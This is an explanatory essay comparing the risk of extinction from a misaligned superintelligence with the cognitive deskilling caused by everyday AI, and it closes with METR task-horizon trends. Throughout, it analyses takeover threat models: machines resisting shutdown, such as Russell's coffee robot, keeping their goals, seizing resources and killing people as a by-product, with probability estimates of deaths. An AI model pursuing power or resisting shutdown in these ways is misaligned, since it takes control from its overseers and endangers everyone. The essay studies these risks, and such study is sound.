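# Extinction by superintelligence and cognitive harm from narrow AI: comparing the two dangers

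## What are the two claims, and who makes them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is technology that lets machines do work that people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, planning a route or writing a letter. People who worry about AI disagree over which danger is most serious. Some fear a future machine far cleverer than any human, which could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. Others think that machines already in use do equally serious damage, because people who let software remember, choose and reason for them slowly lose the ability to do it themselves. The fear of a superior machine goes back at least to the 1960s. Writers began comparing the two dangers, in roughly today's terms, around 2015.

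### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* stresses the words "virtually all". A chess program that can beat a grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it only plays chess. A superintelligence would beat the grandmaster and also outdo doctors, lawyers and accountants at their own jobs, but nobody has built one.

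The chess program is narrow AI, meaning AI built for particular tasks, without broad judgement or goals of its own. So are a car's satnav and the software that suggests the next film. General-purpose AI handles many kinds of task but is not superintelligent. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, for example, can draft a complaint to a landlord and then explain a blood test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between narrow and general-purpose systems. It calls the abilities of general-purpose systems "jagged" because they are good at expert-level science questions but poor at counting the objects in a picture.

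An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A large enough asteroid is the usual example. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also count, even if everyone survived it, but a terrible war from which the world recovered would not.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Suppose engineers want a video app to leave people satisfied, but they train it to maximise the minutes that people watch. When the app keeps a tired viewer up until three in the morning, it is doing exactly what its training rewarded. Bengio and colleagues add that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

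Two further terms, agency and human autonomy, describe what people stand to lose. Agency is a person's or society's capacity to form its own aims, choose between options and act on the choice. Someone who follows their phone's route to work without considering another way is using less agency than someone who walks through the park because they like the trees. Human autonomy, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, is similar but also requires that a person has meaningful options and is free from undue outside influence.

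Understanding means grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it, check it and apply it to new cases. A pupil can copy down that three quarters divided by one half is one and a half. A pupil who understands the calculation can also explain why the answer is bigger than three quarters, and can halve a recipe.

### The extinction claim

The argument about superintelligence comes in many forms, most of which reduce to this:

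1. People will build a superintelligence, perhaps soon.
2. Its aims need not include human survival or welfare.
3. It would have the power to act on those aims even if people resisted.
4. A system with that power and those aims would probably kill people or push them aside, because they use resources that it could use and might interfere with it.
5. So humanity may die out, or permanently lose control of its future.

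Short versions of the argument tend to skip premise 4, but the argument needs it to explain why a superintelligence that was indifferent to people would harm them. Indifference alone is not enough, since most people have no interest in beetles and leave most of them alone. Premise 3 is what makes takeover possible, where takeover means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans.

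The statistician I. J. Good supplied the reasoning behind premise 1. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could presumably do the same. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, still uses Good's definition to explain the idea in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*.

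As early as 1959, Good had named both utopia and the extermination of the human race as possible results of building such a machine. According to a Gizmodo article on his paper, people who quote it almost always leave out two of its sentences. Good opens the paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also attaches a condition to his famous remark that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make: it must be "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition already implies premises 2 and 3, because it would be unnecessary if the machine could only be docile.

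Bostrom made Good's condition the main problem. In his best-known thought experiment, somebody tells an AI system to make as many paper clips as possible, and it goes to destructive lengths to get the raw material. The system does this because its goal has nothing to do with people, not because it is malicious.

By 2023, people well outside philosophy were making the claim. That May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers the press calls the godfathers of AI.

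### The erosion claim

The rival argument starts from the present:

1. People already hand judgement, memory and choice to machines, including machines with no broad judgement of their own.
2. Abilities that people stop using fade, and abilities that they never practise do not form.
3. The process is under way and hard to reverse, because each step in it is convenient.
4. Losing these abilities across a whole society would be as grave as what a superintelligence threatens.
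5. So the danger is as serious as the one from superintelligence, and nearer.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an external aid, as in premise 1. Deskilling, the loss in premise 2, means losing a skill or never acquiring it because a tool does the work. Premises 1 to 3, if true, would largely establish that cognitive harm is the "nearer" danger. They don't support the claim that it is "as serious". That claim depends entirely on premise 4, which experiments with satnavs can't settle because it is partly a value judgement.

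The philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasted the two dangers in *The Singularity*, a short 2015 essay for the online magazine Edge. The singularity is the supposed moment when AI surpasses its makers and takes over. Dennett thought it had "the earmarks of an urban legend", and that alarm about it distracted from a nearer disaster, in which people hand authority to machines that are "basically clueless" about almost everything. Premise 3 draws heavily on this essay, where Dennett remarks that each step of the process "makes good local sense".

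Dennett had two separate worries, and later writers mostly took up one or the other. One was over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, by the computer scientist Alan Bundy in Communications of the ACM, bases its whole argument on this worry. It contrasts the "very remote threat" of superhuman AI with the present threat from "subhuman intelligence". Bundy's example is a diagnosis system that is given a case of a disease outside its range and recommends the wrong treatment. That could hurt a patient even if nobody's skills had faded, so Bundy's danger could exist even if premise 2 were false.

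David Krakauer focused on Dennett's other worry, that human skills would wither. Krakauer is a mathematical biologist and the president of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico. In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), he wrote that he feared "an aggressive App" and not HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001*. He meant apps that help people during use but leave them no more capable afterwards.

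The same year, Harris published *Complexity & Stupidity* (2016), a long conversation in which Krakauer complained that people in technology kept arguing about machines turning on their makers. He wanted them to have the "imminent and practical debate" about tools that were already changing how people think. He expected that over the next decade people would outsource so many decisions that only "a tiny particle of freedom" would remain. That decade has now passed, and the forecast is hard to assess because he gave no way to measure the remaining freedom. Harris did not accept that film and book recommendations reduce freedom. He thought they mostly offer people things they like better than a random pick, and he worried more that readers would end up exposed only to views they already held.

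Nir Eisikovits, of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, updated the contrast in 2023, soon after ChatGPT and the extinction statement appeared. In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, he dismissed the paper-clip story as science fiction. He argued that AI is an existential threat in a philosophical sense, because people who leave everyday judgements to algorithms get worse at making them.

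Most of these examples involve narrow AI. Since then, the people who make the erosion claim, including Krakauer, have shifted their focus to general-purpose AI. According to the description of a podcast interview with him, The Generalist's *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), he regards large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as a more immediate threat than the existential risks people usually discuss, because the models erode the ability to think. That wording is the programme's and may be blunter than his own. The underlying idea is still the one from 2016, that a technology can compete with a human ability when it could have trained it. But the technology now covers more than the sense of direction that a satnav competes with, because a chatbot can stand in for almost anything a person does in words.

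Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, call deskilling and addiction "imminent threats" that AI safety research has overlooked. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health, including two on addiction and none on deskilling. The gap is striking, but it measures attention rather than danger, and a keyword search of AI conferences misses work that psychologists and education researchers publish in their own journals. Chalkidis and Søgaard also compare deskilling with hate speech, harmful content, misinformation and malicious use, but not with superintelligence or loss of control, so their figures cannot show that fear of extinction crowds out work on deskilling.

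Students have drawn the contrast too. In *AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender*, Liu (2026) describes Harvard classmates finishing projects with a few prompts. Liu also adds a cause that the older essays lack, which is that students have less reason to start learning if a free tool already outperforms the best they could do after three years of study. This is one writer's testimony, but it suggests that skills may never form for reasons that have little to do with laziness.

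### Sooner, as bad, or the only real danger

People who make the erosion claim often conflate three statements. They may mean that cognitive harm will come sooner than harm from superintelligence, that it is as bad, or that the danger from superintelligence is unreal, which leaves cognitive harm as the thing to worry about. None of these implies another. A flood next week comes sooner than an earthquake in thirty years but may do far less damage. And even if every argument about superintelligence were wrong, fading skills could still be a minor nuisance.

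Bundy thinks narrow AI is the more immediate danger, but not that it is as bad as extinction. He writes in Communications of the ACM that dumb machines endanger individual people but not humanity. His main exception is a machine with authority to fire weapons of mass destruction. In the 1980s Bundy was among the computer scientists who opposed the American plan for a space-based missile shield, which would have had to react within seconds, too fast for any human check. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack. A narrow system could cause a catastrophe this way through error and misplaced trust, without any prior decline in people's ability to think.

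Eisikovits makes both the "sooner" and the "unreal" claims. His view of the size of the harm is more modest than his title suggests, since he expects the species to survive its losses and lead an "impoverished" life. Dennett is harder to place because his argument concerns severity as well as timing. He grants that the singularity is possible in principle and mostly argues that something else is more pressing. But he also thought people had become so dependent on the internet that they could "destroy society in a few days" if it crashed.

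Krakauer has sounded like a supporter of all three at different times. In 2016 he argued that the debate about existing tools was the urgent one. When Leslie (2023), in *FLASHPOINTS #12*, put Hinton's warnings to him, Krakauer replied that there was "no evidence for existential risk", though he allowed that the machines might become more dangerous. The urgent harms he listed then were unfair decisions about loans, bail and racial profiling, and he did not mention cognitive decline. By 2025, if The Generalist describes him fairly, he considered cognitive atrophy the greatest threat. He argues against the extinction claim partly on the grounds that he trusts only arguments with strong precedent. That rule is reasonable for most technologies, but it would exclude even a well-supported warning about an event that has never happened before and could happen only once.

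Leslie replied in the interview that people can worry about both immediate harms and extinction. Bengio, for example, signed the extinction statement in 2023 and chaired the 2026 report, which has one section on loss of control and another on risks to human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues write that individual losses of autonomy could in theory add up until they damage whole institutions, but they call that possibility "highly speculative" and note that researchers lack methods for detecting it.

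The three statements therefore need different evidence. A study showing that satnav users get lost without the device supports "sooner", but only if superintelligence is not about to arrive. "As bad" needs an argument about what makes a human life or a society worth having. To establish "unreal", a critic has to refute one of the first four premises of the extinction claim, and evidence about fading skills is not relevant to any of them.

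The full versions of the two claims rest on these assumptions:

| | Extinction claim | Erosion claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability needed | Superintelligence, or something close to it | Narrow AI is enough; general-purpose AI extends the harm to more tasks |
| Cause | Misaligned aims, together with the power to carry them out | Convenience: people stop practising, or trust output that they should check |
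| Timing | In the future, at a disputed date | Already under way, building up over years |
| Victims | Everyone, including people who never use AI | Users first, then those who depend on their judgement, such as patients and pupils |
| Possibility of recovery | None after extinction, and little after a takeover | Fair for one person who takes up practice again; doubtful once nobody is left to teach the skill |

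## Why would a superintelligence that does not care about people kill them instead of ignoring them?

People who expect a superintelligence to wipe out humanity think it would kill people the way a builder digging the foundations of a house kills the beetles in the soil, without having anything against them. Their case starts from two ideas that Nick Bostrom named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One is that a superintelligence could want almost anything. The other is that almost anything it wanted would give it a reason to gather resources and get rid of threats.

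### Could a brilliant machine have a stupid goal?

The first idea, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" here means that the two can vary independently. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a machine could put any amount of that skill into counting sand. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

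The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. If it is true, we can't count on greater intelligence to bring kindness automatically, but the thesis alone gives no reason to expect a hostile machine. Bostrom added that a goal like calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build in than human values. He wrote that before the arrival of large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and his guess is less safe now.

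Müller (2020) notes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant have argued that more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about human suffering and have no desire to prevent it. Bostrom draws on Hume, but he doesn't think his thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently depends on Hume being right, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning, such as by getting all his dental work moved to Tuesdays.

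Müller and Cannon think this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses (*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, 2021). When people say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. When they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense but deny that the two together imply a threat of extinction.

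Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved program for the board game Go. In the usual story, the program works out that it can't win if somebody switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. To reach that conclusion, it has to reason about the world beyond the board. But a machine that can do this should also be able to ask whether some things matter more than winning at Go. People often do this, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides to let the child win. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why the machine's reasoning would exclude that question.

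Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could question its goal but would probably decide to keep it. It needs a standard to compare two goals, and its only standard is the goal it already has. If someone asked a machine that maximises paper clips whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead, it would work out which choice leads to more paper clips, and in most situations that means keeping its goal. Häggström describes an exception, in which a stronger machine threatens to destroy every paper clip unless the first machine switches to preserving ecosystems, and promises it a mountain of paper clips if it agrees. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so leads to more paper clips.

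This reply assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, and Häggström admits that the reasoning is a little circular. He also lists three conditions, each disputed among philosophers, that would have to hold for moral insight to save people: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them will act on them.

Even if a superintelligence discovered the moral truth, that truth might not favour humans. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on the Oxford University Press blog, considers machines, perhaps designed to be friendly, that reason their way to the correct values, conclude that people do not matter, and reluctantly set them aside. Häggström recalls a more concrete case from Bostrom's 2014 book. If the right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace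 human beings with matter that could feel more pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon have a good point against anyone who is sure that a superintelligence would never revise its goals, but a revised goal could be as bad for people as the original.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paper-clip story "highly unrealistic" because intelligence evolved to help living things survive and flourish, and so comes with values built in. That may be true, but evolution also gave wolves and wasps values, and human welfare isn't among them. Evolution instils the value of survival most reliably, and that value could set a machine against anyone able to switch it off.

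### Why almost any goal needs resources

Bostrom's second idea is instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the first with a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

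Even a machine with a modest goal might keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make exactly 32 paper clips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the machine has nothing better to do and loses nothing by using resources, it keeps checking. Such a machine could have two reasons to kill people. They might threaten it or its goal, and, as Bostrom puts it, they "certainly constitute physical resources".

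Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to make the idea exact. He imagines a rational agent with random goals, and calls an intermediate goal convergent if the agent would more likely than not have reason to pursue it. A simple case shows why power often passes this test. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors. One leads only to outcome A, while the other lets the agent choose between B and C. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the three outcomes, there is a two-in-three chance it will take the second door, which keeps more options open.

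Tarsney proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. Money and an army, for example, open up different possibilities, and which of them gives an agent more power depends on what it wants to do. But the prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it most prefers, so almost every goal would give it a reason to take that chance. Tarsney's result therefore supports worries about a superintelligence more than worries about weaker systems.

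Having a reason to want power doesn't mean an AI system would do anything to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and about fairness. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system has to care so little about people that it will accept their complete loss of power to get what it wants. Ordinary misalignment may fall far short of this. For example, a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but people wouldn't need to fear it.

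Thorstad finds no example of a training failure on anything like the necessary scale. The known cases mostly involve simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

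The exchange shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan and explain what was wrong with it. It is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, since a system can know what people value without sharing those values, and GPT-4o had nothing to lose by refusing in conversation. But Thorstad is right that instrumental convergence alone can't show that a superintelligence would kill people. A machine that cared strongly about people would also have reasons to want resources, but it would stop before killing anyone to get them.

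### From indifference to extinction

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a machine would kill all people and animals if it cared no more about them than about gravel.

His first reason is that a machine could burn plants and animals for energy to get its projects going faster. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning the life on a square metre of the Earth's surface gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there. That gain would be small and could be had only once. But Soares thinks even a small head start would be valuable to a machine with ambitions in space, because the universe is expanding and every delay puts more galaxies permanently out of reach.

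Soares argues that a superintelligence wouldn't have to choose between mining asteroids and harvesting the Earth, even though space holds far more energy than the Earth's forests. If harvesting the living world yields more energy than it uses, an indifferent machine will do that as well. It could also kill everyone indirectly. If it surrounded the sun, the largest source of energy nearby, with collectors to capture its output, the Earth would freeze.

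The argument from lost sunlight is stronger than the one from burning plants, because it doesn't require people or forests to be worth anything as fuel. It does require engineering on a far larger scale than anyone has achieved. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the sun's light, so the machine could leave a gap for it and lose almost no energy, but a completely indifferent machine would have no reason to give up even that much.

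Soares also expects the machine to see people as a possible source of competitors. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could perhaps fight the first even if they could not. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than protecting all the machine's infrastructure against whatever people built next. This argument seems less convincing, since a machine that ruled the world could confiscate the computer chips and let their owners live. It would then have to guard against new chip factories for as long as people were around, but that may not be much trouble for a superintelligence.

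People often object that humans have great power over cows and mostly ignore their wishes, yet don't kill them all. Soares replies that people keep cows because they don't yet know how to turn the same materials into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good, cheap meat, the number of cows could collapse. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and many of those that remain are alive because some people are fond of horses. The superintelligence Soares describes isn't fond of people, so it wouldn't have that reason to keep them alive once they stopped being useful.

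A superintelligence might spare people if it could gain from trading with them. People don't trade with ants, although ants could do useful jobs in spaces too small or dangerous for a person, mainly because nobody can explain the job to them or agree on a price. A superintelligence could talk with people, so they would be better placed than ants to make themselves useful. Soares doubts that this would protect them for long, because a capable enough machine could take people apart and make better trading partners from the same atoms. Nobody knows if that is possible, but even if it isn't, a large supply of ordinary robots could leave people with little to sell.

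Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, brought the argument to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They maintain that people would lose control of a superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, notes that their claim is about a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, which makes it slightly narrower than the title. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, in the book's online supplement, the chapter explains why an AI would have a motive to wipe people out, whether it would value them as trading partners, and why it wouldn't leave them alone in such a big universe, among other questions. Dineen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, describes a passage about how people once fed horses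 and looked after them well.

### The case for being ignored

Others think these scenarios exaggerate how much people would matter. Zeljko Svedic argues that they have an anthropocentric bias, putting humans at the centre of events that may have little to do with them.

This view has some support in nature, where creatures of very unequal power often live side by side without one destroying the other. Sometimes both benefit. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily there. Humans could wipe out bees but need them to pollinate crops. In other cases the two sides keep apart. Swimmers and jellyfish can hurt each other, and a swimmer who sees a jellyfish normally swims somewhere else. Most often the stronger creature ignores the weaker one, as people ignore plankton.

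A superintelligence's greater ability doesn't determine whether it would kill people. It would be much further above people than people are above monkeys, and that would make it easier to avoid people, cooperate with them or kill them. A machine that needed electricity could seize the power stations, or it could invent a better source and leave the stations to their owners.

These animals owe their safety to particular circumstances. Bees are safe from deliberate extermination as long as people can't replace them cheaply. Swimmers leave jellyfish alone because they can swim at another beach. But when people want the place itself, their indifference doesn't protect the species living there. Farmers who clear a rainforest can wipe out species they have never heard of. Counting the peaceful relationships between species is therefore a poor way to predict how a superintelligence would treat people.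 It matters more how much the stronger side's projects overlap with what the weaker side needs to live.

A superintelligence that did not care about people would still kill them if it kept building factories and power plants until their waste heat boiled the oceans. One that wanted only to play Go in a single data centre might be harmless. But many different goals are easier to achieve with more resources, a pattern called instrumental convergence. This is the reason to fear that many of them would lead to building on that scale, and that even the Go player might want more data centres.

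### How much would it have to care?

Ryan Greenblatt accepts most of this but doubts that the machine would be completely indifferent. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he wrote in 2025 for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he assumes that a takeover has happened and asks how many people would die. He agrees with Soares that if the systems had no motive at all to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks a tiny amount of concern could be enough to prevent this, because saving people would take so few resources.

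Keeping people alive would hinder the machines mainly by delaying their industrial expansion. Greenblatt guesses that the delay would be less than a month, and thinks it would very likely be less than a year. The machines would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space.

Greenblatt puts the chance that the machines would have at least this slight motive to spare people at about 85%. The motive might be left over from their training, or others, such as aliens they met later, might offer them something in return for sparing people. He also includes "acausal trade", a speculative kind of bargain in which two parties that can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do.

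Slight concern for people might still fail to protect them. The machines might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. Several of them might be in an industrial race in which none could risk slowing down. Or they might neglect to protect people, as human organisations often neglect easy tasks that are nobody's priority. Greenblatt gives these failures a 20% chance, so slight concern would be enough 80% of the time. Multiplying that by the 85% chance that the machines have such concern gives 68%, so he estimates a chance of about 70% that they have it and that it saves people from industrial expansion.

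He then makes small adjustments. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the machines would care a good deal more than slightly, which makes failure a little less likely, and they might not want to expand quickly at all. He ends up with about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Expansion is only one way people could die. The machines might kill large numbers of people to gain or keep power. They might also want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them, perhaps because training had left the machines with a strange preference about humans.

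| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance that it causes extinction | Other figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| An active wish to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The struggle for power, if expansion has not already caused extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Greenblatt combines these into a chance of about 25% that everyone dies. In the remaining 75% of cases, he thinks around 35% of people would die on average. The expected share of deaths is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51, or about half of everyone alive. This is an average over very different outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity would survive.

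All these inputs are guesses. Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic "very speculative", and the final figures depend heavily on the 85%. One reader who replied to Redwood Research put the chance that the machines would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. With that figure and Greenblatt's 80%, the chance that slight concern saves people from industrial expansion falls from about 70% to between 8 and 12%.

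Soares would also want a much lower figure than 85%. He thinks making a machine care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In the supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, the answer to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* is "Not in the way that matters." An AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time doesn't necessarily have 95% of a kind person's values. It might have come to want something that merely resembles human happiness, and decide that easily made imitations of people would provide this better than real ones.

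Those who agree with Greenblatt can point out that humans often care a little about creatures at their mercy, and that today's AI systems learn from human writing. The disagreement is about whether this training produces a faint but real concern for people or only habits that look like concern while the system is weak. Nobody has been able to test this on a superintelligence, and studies of current models can give only indirect evidence.

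In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin raises a different objection, that either few people or nearly everyone would probably die. He argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and would either stop the machines early or give them a reason to kill everyone who was left. Armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths while they work, but deaths can rise suddenly once they fail. He compares this with fatal airliner accidents, of which roughly half kill everyone on board and only a few kill around half the passengers.

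Levin puts the chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo, at 29%. He gives an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these include futures without a takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

That last figure makes sense only if hardly any takeovers are bloodless, and that assumption is the most doubtful part of his view. A machine could gain control gradually, with people's cooperation, and give them nothing obvious to fight until it was too late. The comparison with airliners is also shaky, because a superintelligence that cared slightly about people could choose how many to spare, which a crashing plane can't do. Levin's best point is that a war against such a machine would probably not stop halfway.

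Greenblatt and Levin also disagree about what counts as survival. Levin puts extinction in the same category as a remnant of humanity living in a zoo. Greenblatt counts people in a zoo as alive, and also people in a shelter on a planet whose oceans have boiled away. He would include people whose minds the machines had copied into computers, if those people had agreed, and thinks this might take as little as a trillionth of the machines' resources. He estimates that some people would survive about three quarters of takeovers. How many people would survive is a separate question from how much a future without human power would be worth. The survivors would have no power, so they could not protect themselves if the machines stopped caring about them.

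## How near is superintelligence, and would it be out of human control?

Nobody had built a superintelligence by December 2026. The extinction claim holds only if somebody builds one and people then cannot control it. The best evidence on timing comes from tests of how much work AI models can do unaided and estimates of how much they speed up AI research. The evidence on control is more indirect, because researchers can only study systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

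### How long a task can AI finish?

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps on their own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

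To find that length, METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

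A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

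In March 2025, the best AI models had an even chance of finishing a software task about an hour long. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon had reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It was doubling about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours, which is about 2.6 doublings away, or nine and a half months at that rate. If the trend holds, a public model would have an even chance of finishing a month-long software task by about September 2027.

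The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put November's figure between 12 and 62 hours, and would move the projected date for month-long tasks about four months earlier or later.

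Forecasters have struggled to keep up with the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January, when the record was about five hours, that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model scored about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in March Cotra raised the guess to over 100. METR's November figure is much closer to the first guess, but the comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks by then.

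### What the time horizon leaves out

A month-long task on METR's test is much tidier than a month of work in a real job. METR chooses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and says the fair human comparison is a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for many jobs.

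The time-horizon scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The chart therefore exaggerates how much AI improved while the best horizons rose from about 2 minutes to 30. This matters less for an extrapolation that starts at 27 hours, because Fithian found that outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time task length is multiplied by the same factor.

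A bigger problem appears when companies count what agents do in ordinary work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates for its own researchers' assignments:

| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

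OpenAI's agents still failed more than half the time on jobs of two to four hours, when METR's tests suggested that agents could handle jobs of more than a day. Results also varied with the type of work, as the agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Naam (2026) emphasizes this gap the most, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam compared the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, as extrapolated from METR's chart, with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work. For the same models, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

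Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat the chart as a forecast of what AI can do in an office. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give agents, so better models might not explain the whole rise. Some of the failures may also have been on tasks nobody could have done, an objection Naam discusses.

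### From software tasks to superintelligence

A superintelligence has to outdo people in virtually every field, so even an AI system that could do a month of programming would not be one. But such a system could lead to one if, as I. J. Good suggested long ago, a machine able to design better machines could set off an intelligence explosion. To start this process, AI companies would need only a machine that was good at AI research.

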